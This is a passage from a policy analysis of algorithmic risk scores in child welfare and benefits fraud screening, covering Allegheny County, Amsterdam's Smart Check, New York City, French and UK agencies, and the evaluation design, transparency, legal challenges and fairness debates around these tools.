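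When a score supported their view, caseworkers accepted it and moved on, and the researchers heard nobody question it. Caseworkers ignored middling scores because these did not point to a decision either way, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered care, but the teams discussed only the score.

When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked details about the current situation. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new allegation. Others were guesses, because the caseworkers had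 little training in how the model worked.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider whether cuts were signs of abuse. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team passed it to colleagues who were already dealing with the family. The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions, but the sample was small enough that they could have missed a modest one. Caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have affected what they said.

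This pattern poses a problem for fairness because a team that already views Black families more harshly can treat a high score as confirmation and explain away a low one. The transcripts don't show whether that happened. Grimon and Mills saw signs of the reverse, as low scores seemed to give workers the confidence not to investigate Black families. Training and local habits may determine which occurs, so a result from one county may not hold in another.

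Habits can also weaken a tool's effect over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western US county where a technical fault meant teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to scores slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and led teams to use a less intrusive form of assessment for some families. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change, and the effects faded after the early months.

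### Tools used during investigations

A tool used later in the process can have different effects. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) analysed 1,028,074 investigations in 121 counties across eight states where investigators adopted risk scores between 2016 and 2019. The most widely used tool flagged children with a predicted risk above 50% for an extra review. Eiermann matched each investigation after adoption with similar earlier ones in the same county, then compared how often the agency confirmed maltreatment.

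With the tools, confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children, did not change significantly among white children, and rose among high-risk and poor children. The tools did not reduce the chance that the agency would confirm maltreatment again within a year. Their effects varied between counties.

An agency that compared outcomes only by race would have seen an improvement and missed the growing burden on poor families. Whether that burden was unfair depends on whether the extra confirmations were correct, which Eiermann did not test. The comparison also left out counties that never adopted a tool, because they differed in too many ways from those that did. Eiermann adjusted for trends over time and checked for a jump at the adoption date, but a national change in practice could still explain part of such a small effect.

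A newer trial had results more favourable to the tools. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County scores for a random subset of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access to scores increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that access widened racial disparities, but an effect as small as the one estimated in Allegheny would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

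### Planning an evaluation of a new pilot

An agency planning a pilot should randomly decide which households' scores staff will see, and keep each household in the same group if somebody reports it again. It should also calculate scores for the other households, so that evaluators can compare families at the same level of risk. If the tool will also set a default decision, staff should see scores without the default for a third group, because Allegheny's results suggest that the default may matter more than the score.

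A trial also has to be large. Detecting a 3.3-point change in a racial gap with 80% power would take about 28,000 referrals, half of them involving Black children. The referrals would be divided equally between staff who see the scores and staff who don't. Allegheny's screeners handled about 8,000 neglect referrals a year in the data used by Rittenhouse and colleagues, so even that county would need about three and a half years. Smaller agencies could pool their results if they agreed in advance to use the same outcomes and racial categories. The ten jurisdictions with federal grants have a good opportunity to do this if several of them use their tools to screen calls.

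If an agency can't randomise, it needs several years of earlier decisions, recalculated scores for those years and a group of cases the tool doesn't affect. It should avoid changing other policies at the same time. Evaluators should examine each year separately, since an average across years can hide an effect that fades.

In either design, staff should record a provisional decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards, with a reason for any override. Evaluators can then find out whether staff override scores more readily for some groups, and what would happen if they stopped. Before the trial begins, evaluators should publish the outcomes and groups they will compare, including poor families as well as racial groups. At least one outcome should come from outside the agency, such as injuries treated in hospital.

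The agency should also give the work to people with no stake in the tool and let them publish their findings in their own words. Allegheny released the full Stanford evaluation alongside its own summary, so readers can see that the evaluators were more cautious than the county.

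## Testing whether families can learn of, understand and contest a score

People use the word "transparency" for four kinds of openness, including publishing evaluations of a tool and telling a family its score and the records behind it. An agency can offer one without the others, so an evaluator should check each separately. For example, anyone can read the Stanford evaluations of Allegheny's tool, but a mother whose home the county has investigated can't use them to find out her household's score, or whether it depended on someone else's jail record misfiled under her name.

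| | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Public disclosure** | The public can find out that the tool exists and what it does | Look for the tool on the agency's website or an official register. The entry should name the target outcome, the inputs and what staff do with a flag |
| **Outside inspection** | Researchers and journalists can examine how the tool works and how well | Request the code, the weights and the error rates by group, and record what the agency sends and how long it takes |
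| **Individual notice** | A flagged person learns of the flag and the reasons for it | Ask for the letter that flagged people receive and look for the sentence about the score |
| **Recourse** | The person can correct the data and challenge what followed | Put a known mistake in a test file and try to correct it through the agency's own procedure. See whether staff recalculate the score and reconsider the decision |

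Recourse depends on notice, because nobody contests a flag they have never heard of.

### Amsterdam, Allegheny and New York

Amsterdam was the most open to outside inspection. Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents, code and data in January 2023, while Smart Check was still in development, and the city complied immediately. The newsroom had argued for more than a year over similar requests to other governments. Amsterdam also runs tests for outsiders on records that it can't legally hand over, a practice other agencies could copy.

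The city's entry in the Algorithm Register describes the model's purpose and procedures well. It lists the kinds of data the model used, links to a data protection assessment and sets out who reviewed a flag. But the entry is out of date. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot, but it still describes the pilot's outcome as undecided. It also lists better accuracy than staff as an advantage, which the pilot did not confirm.

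According to the entry, the model made clear which data had led to a flag, which helped the employee reading the file. The entry describes no way for the applicant to see the same explanation or object to the flag. Dutch law lets applicants object to a refusal of benefits, but a flag is only a preparatory step, which people generally can't challenge separately. An applicant whom the city investigated for a month and then paid in full would therefore have had little legal basis for an objection.

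Allegheny County is unusually open with the public. It publishes an ethical review and several outside evaluations, including a 2018 study of how staff adapted to the tool. It also posts its replies to critics such as the Associated Press and the writer Virginia Eubanks. The county opened its model to the ACLU for an audit, and few agencies have given outside auditors that access.

Families get much less information. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer who investigated these tools, said she knew of no agency that told parents or their lawyers the score, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, published in late 2023. In WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, Robin Frank, who defends parents in Pittsburgh, described having to fight the tool without being able to see it. Families also seem to have little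 chance of correcting a record, which matters more in a model where some inputs never expire. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups behind the ACLU audit, lists the lack of any "mechanism to amend past data" among the audit's findings.

New York City tells the public that its severe-harm model exists, but not much else about it. The city's Office of Technology & Innovation keeps a register of 55 tools, four of them from the child welfare agency. The entry for the severe-harm model explains the target outcome and the review that follows a flag, but describes the inputs only as administrative data about past and current child welfare involvement. It does not mention that the model uses a family's neighbourhood and the mother's age, which The Markup revealed through a records request.

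The two accounts differ in other ways. The register dates the training data to 2014–2016, while The Markup describes cases from 2013 and 2014. According to the register, the tool does not support decisions about services beyond selecting cases for review, but an agency spokesperson told The Markup that a review can lead to service referrals. Both statements can be true, because people, not the tool, make those decisions. But a parent reading the register would think that a flag led only to a check on paperwork.

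The agency doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said the evidence the agency hands over in those cases gives no sign that the tool was used. The agency acknowledges in its audit that the model's predictions are more likely to be wrong than right, which is expected when severe harm is rare. With about 3,000 reviews a year, more than 1,500 investigations get extra scrutiny without the predicted harm following, and none of those families can ask why. The agency has not studied how the extra review affects what happens to them.

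| | Amsterdam | Allegheny County | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public disclosure** | Yes, but the register entry is out of date | Yes | Partial, with important inputs missing |
| **Outside inspection** | Yes, including tests on real data | Mostly, through evaluations and the ACLU audit | Little without a records request |
| **Individual notice** | None described in the register | None known | No |
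| **Recourse** | Objection to the benefit decision, but no described route for the flag | No known way to contest a score | No known way to contest a flag |

All three systems do better in the top half of the table than in the bottom half. Management can publish a report with one decision, while notice and recourse require staff to answer individual people and sometimes to admit a mistake.

### France and the United Kingdom

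Other benefits agencies have done worse on the first two checks. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias, so there were no results to request. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained and published the code of two older versions of the model in 2023. In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

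The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested the model it uses to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. The public learned this after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request. The department had promised in 2023 to report to Parliament every year on how its data analytics affected protected groups.

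The department considered the model reasonable and proportionate because a person makes the final decision on each flagged claim. That doesn't make up for the delay to a claimant's advance, which people usually request because they have run out of money. An analysis of averages also doesn't show claimants any errors in their own cases that they could correct.

### Why an explainable model is not enough

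Suppose a simplified version of Amsterdam's explainable model adds up points and flags anyone with 56 or more. An applicant starts with 34 points, gets 9 for having claimed benefits before and 18 for having three registered addresses, and reaches 61. One of the addresses is a duplicate that the city forgot to delete. With two addresses, the applicant would get 6 points instead of 18, for a total of 49, and would not be flagged.

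The model is fully explainable, and anyone who knew where the applicant lived could spot the mistake from the explanation in seconds. But the employee who reads the explanation doesn't know where the applicant lives, and the applicant never sees it. Even an applicant who saw it would need a way to get the duplicate deleted and an official required to rerun the score before the investigation began.

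Some accurate explanations also don't help an applicant get a score changed. The 9 points for an earlier claim are correct, and the applicant can't undo having been poor. The applicant can only challenge the rule itself, by arguing that a past claim shouldn't count against anyone. An individual complaint procedure is badly suited to that argument, so it has to be made in public, with evidence from outside inspection.

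Allegheny's second model was a regression, which is among the simplest kinds of model these tools use. Although researchers could examine its weights, parents could not see their own scores. Even the screener, who may see only a label, could not explain the reasons for a score to a parent who asked.

People can have recourse even when a model is complicated. An agency could send them the facts it holds about them and let them dispute each one, without explaining how the model combines those facts. This would be less satisfying than a proper explanation, but it would have helped the applicant with the duplicate address.

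### Reasons for secrecy

Benefits offices worry most that people will game the score. If applicants knew that a third registered address raised it, a dishonest one might leave an address off the form. This worry is reasonable for facts that applicants supply themselves and the office can't verify, but it is much weaker for official records, such as old jail records, because people can't change them to avoid a flag. Most of Allegheny's inputs come from official records. An office can also publish the list of inputs, keep the exact threshold private, and tell people why they were flagged once the investigation has closed.

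In child welfare, the equivalent fear is that a warning would let an abusive parent coach a child or hide evidence. New York's model runs on day 10 of an investigation, when the parents would normally already know about the case. Telling them that a model had also picked it for review would give a dangerous parent little new information. The fear is more justified at the hotline stage, before anyone has visited. If the county notified a family whose referral it had screened out, the parents could also retaliate against whoever they suspected of calling. These are good reasons to tell only the families that the agency investigates, and to wait until the first visit.

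Privacy is a harder problem, because a household score draws on several people's records. A letter explaining that a family scored 18 partly because of psychiatric treatment might reveal a partner's diagnosis to the other parent. Agencies also have to protect callers' identities. They could list each adult's own records for that adult and describe the rest only in general terms, such as "another household member's history". A lawyer could see the full explanation under a court order that limits its use. Some people would still get only a partial explanation, which is better than getting no explanation.

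Officials also worry about stigma. Allegheny keeps the score from investigators so that a high number won't bias what they see in the home. If parents receive the score, it may reach a judge, who could take a 19 as evidence of guilt. This risk is real, but it comes from how officials use the number, and parents could decide for themselves whether to raise it in court. Thad Paul, a manager at a county child welfare agency, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Medical Xpress (2022) that it was "unethical not to share the score with families", because families already have so little power in these cases. The same story reported that Oregon did not share scores from its own tool, which it later dropped.

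Cost is the weakest objection. New York would have to send about 60 letters a week.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Authorities using such a system must register it, assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell people that they are subject to it. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on its output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role. A model that only selects files for investigation still seems to assess eligibility where the investigation determines whether the person gets paid, though a benefits office might argue otherwise. The list of high-risk uses does not mention child protection investigations.

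These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes benefits. An office relying on the postponement would need to check the Act's current text.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected, subject to exceptions in national law. Article 22 also restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies usually reply that a member of staff makes the final decision, as Amsterdam did. That reply became harder to rely on in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself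 count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rate at which staff override flags is therefore evidence of whether Article 22 applies, as well as a measure of how they use the tool.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The company has to explain intelligibly how it used her data, and handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could show how different data would have changed the result. The applicant with the duplicate address, for example, could be told, "With two addresses, you would not have been flagged."

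The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, but organisations must still tell people about significant ones and let them contest the result and ask for human intervention.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague found that the law behind the Dutch government's SyRI system violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI linked records on work, housing, debts, benefits and other matters to produce reports on people who might be committing fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it, and without the model or its indicators the court could not check whether the system discriminated. The law also didn't require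 officials to tell people that they were the subject of a risk report.

The court treated secrecy as a defect in its own right, so an agency can't make up for it by showing that its scores are accurate. However, the court did not ban using linked data to fight fraud, and Amsterdam developed Smart Check after the ruling.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

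Courts have applied these principles to algorithms. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many had their budgets cut without a usable explanation. The state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, federal courts found the state's notices inadequate, and in 2016 a judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits.

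Starting in 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and demand repayment with heavy penalties. A state review of 22,427 accusations made without human involvement found that 93% were wrong. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution.

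These cases help someone who has lost money more than a family that a model has only flagged for investigation, because courts generally don't treat an investigation by itself as a deprivation. A parent whose child the agency removes is entitled to a hearing, but the judge asks whether the child is safe at home and may never consider how the case came to be investigated. Legislation could add protections. New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require a civil rights audit before a state or local agency used such a tool, and would give people notice and a right to contest the decision.

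### The Hackney family

The Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans disability discrimination by state and local governments, offers another route. In late 2022 several people filed complaints with the US Justice Department about Allegheny's tool, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*. At various times, the tool had used records of disability payments and diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. The county answered that these data were "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. It also said it had removed some of the inputs over the years.

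Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or on a computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. That is a fair point against singling out the algorithm, but it doesn't settle whether using this information is legal. Under federal rules, criteria that tend to screen out disabled people from public services must be necessary. Whether the rule covers a decision to investigate someone is debatable. If it does, necessity would be difficult to show, because the ACLU audit found that the model ranked children almost as well without behavioural health records.

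Robin Frank filed one of the complaints for Andrew and Lauren Hackney. In autumn 2021 their seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottle, and their doctor sent them to hospital, where staff diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes what followed, based on the couple's court complaint. On 10 November a caller told the state hotline that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often to feed the baby. A caseworker noted that the family fed her two or three times a day. The parents say they fed her six to nine times a day and that the caseworker misunderstood them. The county took the child into foster care on 18 November.

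Frank says that when the couple asked how to get her back, a caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county's spokesman declined to discuss the case, according to ABC 17 News. Frank's account is second-hand, and it conflicts with the county's rule that caseworkers never see the score. Either a caseworker learned the score despite the rule, or someone misremembered or misused the phrase. The Hackneys would know which of these happened if the county gave families written notice of their scores.

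The couple sued on 29 February 2024, a month after a family court judge agreed that the county could seek a permanent home for their daughter with her foster parents. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* lists the defendants as the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors, and the claims as disability discrimination, conspiracy and violations of due process. The county has not commented on the suit. NCCPR (2026) wrote in April, citing a later WPXI report, that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the suit. That ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't establish that they are true.

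Neither Ward nor WPXI mentions the screening tool in describing the lawsuit. The hotline caller named the parents' disabilities, so the county's staff could take those disabilities into account without a model. The couple could win without proving anything about the algorithm, and a loss would not necessarily mean the court had examined it. To find out whether the score played any part, their lawyers would need the score, the inputs behind it and a record of what the screener saw on the day of the call.

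## Deciding whether the tool should be used at all

Even if an agency told every family its score and corrected every mistake in the file, it would still have to decide whether to score families at all. Fairness formulas can't settle this, because they count flags regardless of what the agency does with them. Whether the tool is fair in practice depends on who gets help and who gets investigated after a flag, and on whether the people affected had a say in using the tool.

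### The same score with two uses

Suppose a model scores 5,000 newborns in each of two groups for their risk of removal from home by age three.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, later removed** | 90 | 20 |
| **Flagged, not later removed** | 410 | 130 |
| **Not flagged, later removed** | 60 | 30 |

If the agency investigates every flagged family, Group A does worse, with 410 needless investigations to Group B's 130. If the agency instead offers flagged families help that they can refuse, a wrong flag does a family little harm, and the worse mistake is failing to flag a family that needed help. The model fails to flag 60% of those families in Group B and 40% in Group A, so Group B now does worse with the same scores.

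Allegheny County uses a risk score to decide what help to offer families in Hello Baby, a voluntary programme it launched in 2020 for families with children under three. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes three tiers. Every family with a newborn can use a website and a support line. Outreach workers contact families with moderate predicted risk. The programme offers families with the highest predicted risk a social worker and an engagement specialist, who can help with nappies, a threatened eviction or addiction treatment. The model uses 59 facts from county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home by age three.

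The argument for scoring newborns is that a hotline tool comes too late for many children. In more than half of the county's child deaths and near-deaths from abuse or neglect, nobody had previously referred the child. Existing home visiting programmes mostly served families with lower needs.

The developers also left out treatment records from Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, because the county had no matching records for privately insured parents. That avoids a fault the ACLU team found in the screening tool. But despite the developers' stated rule against means-tested data, the inputs they tried included public housing support, which also goes to poorer families.

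Take-up has been moderate. *Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) reports that by 2023 staff had reached 79% of families in the top tier and that 41% of those reached had enrolled, which is about a third of the tier. Of the families who enrolled, 36% went on to use services such as case management, or roughly 12% of the tier. The programme has since grown, and 1,830 high-risk families enrolled in 2024–25 (Allegheny County, 2025).

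Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in a companion paper also called *Hello Baby*, found fewer investigations, and fewer substantiated ones, after the launch than before. Foster care placements, which the model predicts, showed no clear change. The researchers compared the county only with its own past, and the programme began in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected how often people reported children. Neither paper's abstract breaks the results down by race.

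### Ethical reviews and critics

Before Allegheny County launched its screening tool, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed its ethics. According to NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), they considered the tool ethical partly because it did not score every child at birth. NCCPR opposes the tool and objects that one reviewer was a faculty colleague of a developer. If NCCPR's account is right, the county could not extend that approval to Hello Baby, which scores every newborn unless the parents opt out. A model needs a new ethical review whenever an agency puts it to a new use.

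The county commissioned two more reviews, from Deborah Daro, a child welfare researcher, and Michael Veale, who studies technology policy. Both reviews were broadly favourable but raised problems that NCCPR has taken up.

Parents first hear around the time of the birth that they can opt out, and a postcard follows. Daro wrote that this "passive consent" is appropriate only if the risk is minimal and written approval is impractical. The county replied that running the model "commits clients to nothing". Families don't have to accept services, but the county has still searched their records. NCCPR argues that an opt-in box would be just as practical. It would protect privacy better, though it might miss some of the families the programme is most meant to reach.

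The law requires staff who visit families to report suspected abuse, and these staff know which tier each family is in. Daro warned that this knowledge could make them less forgiving of minor concerns. Vaithianathan and colleagues reply that the evidence points to a small effect at most. If a third of the 410 wrongly flagged families in Group A enrolled and staff reported one in 20 of them, about seven would be reported, whereas all 410 would be investigated if the tool were used to select families for investigation. An offer can still harm families, though much less than an investigation would.

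Veale was concerned that the county might later use the scores for something else, and he suggested a legally binding limit. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* page calls the programme "unaffiliated with child protective services", but the same department runs both. Allegheny County DHS (2020) promises that opting out or refusing services won't affect a family's child welfare case. NCCPR predicts that after a widely reported death, officials would give investigators the scores. Nobody can know in advance whether they would, but a department can drop its own policy more easily than it can change a law.

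### Green's argument against judging one decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that fairness formulas define the problem too narrowly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fairness formula covers a single decision point, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial.
2. Groups often reach that point with unequal risk because society has treated them unequally. The difference can be real, and not just an error in the records.
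3. The decision then harms the people it rates as high risk.
4. Even a perfectly accurate tool would therefore turn past injustice into new harm, while passing the tests for calibration and equal error rates.
5. So passing those tests can't show that a tool makes policy more just. Reformers also have to deal with what happens before and after the decision.

The fourth step is easy to check in the hypothetical county used earlier to measure over-representation. A tool that made no mistakes there would flag 30 in every 1,000 Black children and 10 in every 1,000 white children for investigation.

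Green proposes two kinds of reform. The "relational response" reduces differences in risk that exist between groups before a decision, and the "structural response" reduces the harm that results from the decision. In child welfare, the first could mean help with housing, and the second could mean answering some neglect reports with practical support instead of an investigation. An agency should consider whether an algorithm would help only after it has chosen reforms. Green still accepts ordinary fairness formulas for decisions where neither problem is present.

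Green develops the argument using pretrial detention and mentions child welfare only in passing. The third step is weaker in child welfare. Detention mainly harms the defendant, but an investigation that burdens a parent may protect a child in the same family. If an agency investigated fewer Black families to spare the parents, it could leave some Black children unprotected.

The word "escape" in Green's title is also an overstatement. The two groups of newborns have unequal error rates whether the score leads to an investigation or an offer. The inequality matters less when it leads to an offer, which is the more modest claim Green makes elsewhere in the article.

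### The case for a tool while reform waits

The best reply to Green is that an agency has to choose whom to investigate today. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's human services department, told the Associated Press that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Without a tool, screeners would still choose which families to investigate, but with less help. If a tool narrows racial gaps, as Allegheny's seems to have done, rejecting it until society is fairer leaves families with the wider gaps.

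Green answers that agencies don't have to choose between an algorithm and the status quo, because they have many partial reforms available. That is right, but most of those reforms could be combined with a tool. For example, a county could stop taking anonymous calls and also show its screeners a score.

An agency should compare a tool with other ways to improve the same decision, such as more screeners or a second review of borderline calls, because they compete for money. Kath Xu, an ACLU lawyer, questioned whether a tool that had cost Allegheny over a million dollars was the best use of its resources, given how often screeners disagreed with it. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants.

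The reply succeeds if an agency has evidence from live cases that the gap narrowed, but it is much weaker if the agency only expects the gap to narrow. According to Nextgov, an internal federal report found that the benefits of modernising risk assessment outweigh the risks, but such a general judgement can't show what staff in a particular county will do with a score.

### A simulation of New York's foster care system

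A tool that works in one place may also conflict with another place's goals. *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to test whether adopting a screening model like Allegheny's would reduce the number of children in care in New York State and whether it would improve racial equity.

The researchers used records from 2000 to 2017 to estimate how many Black and white children entered care each month and how long they stayed. They divided stays into short and long. Among children who entered at age 10, the median long stay was 680 days for white children and 804 days for Black children. The median short stay for white children of that age was 10 days. Before the researchers added the screening model, their simulation closely matched the actual numbers in care in 2018.

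The records cover only children in foster care, so the researchers had to assume what happened earlier. In the main version, they assumed that staff screened in 70% of the children who would have long stays and 10% of those who would have short ones. They also assumed that investigators substantiated the same percentages of the cases they received, and that those children entered care. The researchers then let the model make every screening decision by itself.

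The number of children in care rose in every version tested. As the model got better at telling the two types of case apart, long stays increased and their racial gap widened, while short stays fell and their gap narrowed. Greater racial bias in who gets reported also led to larger disparities.

Much of the increase follows from the assumptions. Of 100 reported children who would have long stays, staff screen in 70, and 49 enter care. A model that identified all 100 would screen them all in, and 70 would enter care if investigators still substantiated 70%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that investigators who received more cases might substantiate a smaller share. An agency could also raise the threshold, which the simulation did not test.

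The simulation therefore isn't a forecast, and it differs from Allegheny, where people make the decisions. But it shows that a more accurate tool doesn't necessarily reduce the number of children in care or the racial gap. The additional children would be ones the present system considers in need of care, so whether the increase is a failure depends on whether the system is right about them. An agency that wants fewer children in care should run this kind of simulation on its own records before buying a tool.

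### What affected people say

For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants examined invented cases based on Allegheny's data and compared pairs of children. They also said whether a fair tool should meet each of three criteria for five characteristics, including race and use of public assistance.

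Equalised odds was supported in 66.7% of answers, with eight of the 12 people supporting it for every characteristic. Statistical parity was supported in 43.3% of answers, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 41.7%. Many people wanted accuracy to be both high and equal, but some would not lower accuracy for one group to match another. Several opposed statistical parity because they thought the groups' risks differed.

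The participants split evenly on race. Six wanted the tool to ignore it, while some of the others thought using race could help correct past discrimination. The participants agreed unanimously on only one of 14 pairs of cases.

Twelve people can't represent everyone affected, and the researchers did not seek out parents who had been investigated. Some participants took the questions to be about what a fair tool must achieve, and others about what would be enough to make it fair. The main questions were about how a tool should treat people, so the percentages don't show whether participants wanted a tool at all.

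Amsterdam's Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, did consider whether the city should use Smart Check at all. City staff presented the tool to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the City of Amsterdam, the council objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the model used too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that the city was using algorithms without transparency or democratic control. The council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would be processing the data of 97 honest applicants to find three dishonest ones.

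The city treated the council's advice to stop as advice on design. It removed age and some other inputs and carried on, though it credits the council with a "crucial role" in the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told journalists in a story republished by the Pulitzer Center that the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That emotion was reasonable after the childcare benefits scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the existing process was also discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

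Officials who don't rely on benefits may also misjudge how recipients feel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that people who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. A right of appeal is still worth having, but an agency shouldn't assume that offering one will lead recipients to consent to the tool.

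### Why some agencies stopped and Los Angeles went ahead

American agencies have given different reasons for their decisions.

| Agency | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Stopped exploring a statewide model after spending $195,273 | Concerns about racial equity |
| **Illinois** | Dropped its tool in 2017 | The tool was not predicting the worst cases |
| **Oregon** | Replaced its screening tool in 2022, after four years | A different process would lead to more racially equitable decisions |
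| **Los Angeles County** | Tried a model in three offices and kept using it | The model helps isolate the highest-risk cases under investigation |

Putnam-Hornstein's team developed both the California and Los Angeles models. The state based its decision on racial equity, while the county went ahead because it wanted to find dangerous cases while it faced an audit over several children's deaths. That goal doesn't address the state's concern. In the city of Lancaster, 22% of children are Black, but the Associated Press reported that nearly half of the investigations flagged for extra scrutiny in the first few months involved Black children. The county also used the tool to review investigations of low-risk Black families where investigators had found nothing, which could help reduce needless investigations.

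California's statement included no figures, so another agency can't tell how large a disparity the state expected. The state also called it unethical to score families who have had no contact with child welfare, in a passage quoted by NCCPR. That objection applies to Hello Baby but not to a tool that scores only reported families.

Illinois's reason is the simplest, because a tool that misses the children it is meant to find isn't worth having, even if it treats every group equally. Whether Oregon's reason holds depends on what replaced its tool. A manual tool can also be biased, so the state would need to compare screening decisions before and after the change to know whether it had helped.

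### Keep, change, restrict or withdraw

An agency has good reason to keep a tool if evidence from live cases shows that staff make better decisions with it and that gaps by race and income don't widen. A randomised trial is the best source of that evidence. Good results on old records aren't enough, since Smart Check did well before its pilot but not during it. The agency should also let families see and contest their scores, and set a date to review the decision.

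Using the scores to offer families help, instead of to investigate them, makes sense when the scores identify children who come to harm but wrong flags fall mostly on one group. Allegheny's scores were linked to injuries treated in hospital, which is evidence that they identify such children, although the link was weaker for Black children. The agency needs useful help to offer, enough places for the families it flags and a legal barrier between the offer and investigators. If few families accept, or visiting staff report many of them to child protection, the new use isn't working.

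If only one part of the tool is at fault, the agency can restrict the tool. It could drop an input that adds little accuracy, stop scoring an age group for which the model performs badly, or show scores without a default decision. These restrictions also need testing. Allegheny's high-risk default may account for much of the lasting reduction in the screening gap, so removing it to protect families from automatic decisions could widen the gap again.

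An agency should withdraw a tool if the tool does no better than staff on live cases, or if the agency can't find a reasonably unbiased outcome for it to predict. Strong opposition from the people affected should also count in favor of withdrawal, especially if the agency can't show that it needs the tool. Staff will still choose whom to investigate after a tool is withdrawn, so the agency should measure their error rates by group, as it would have done for the model. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased, and by June 2025 it had postponed a promised report on those biases several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.
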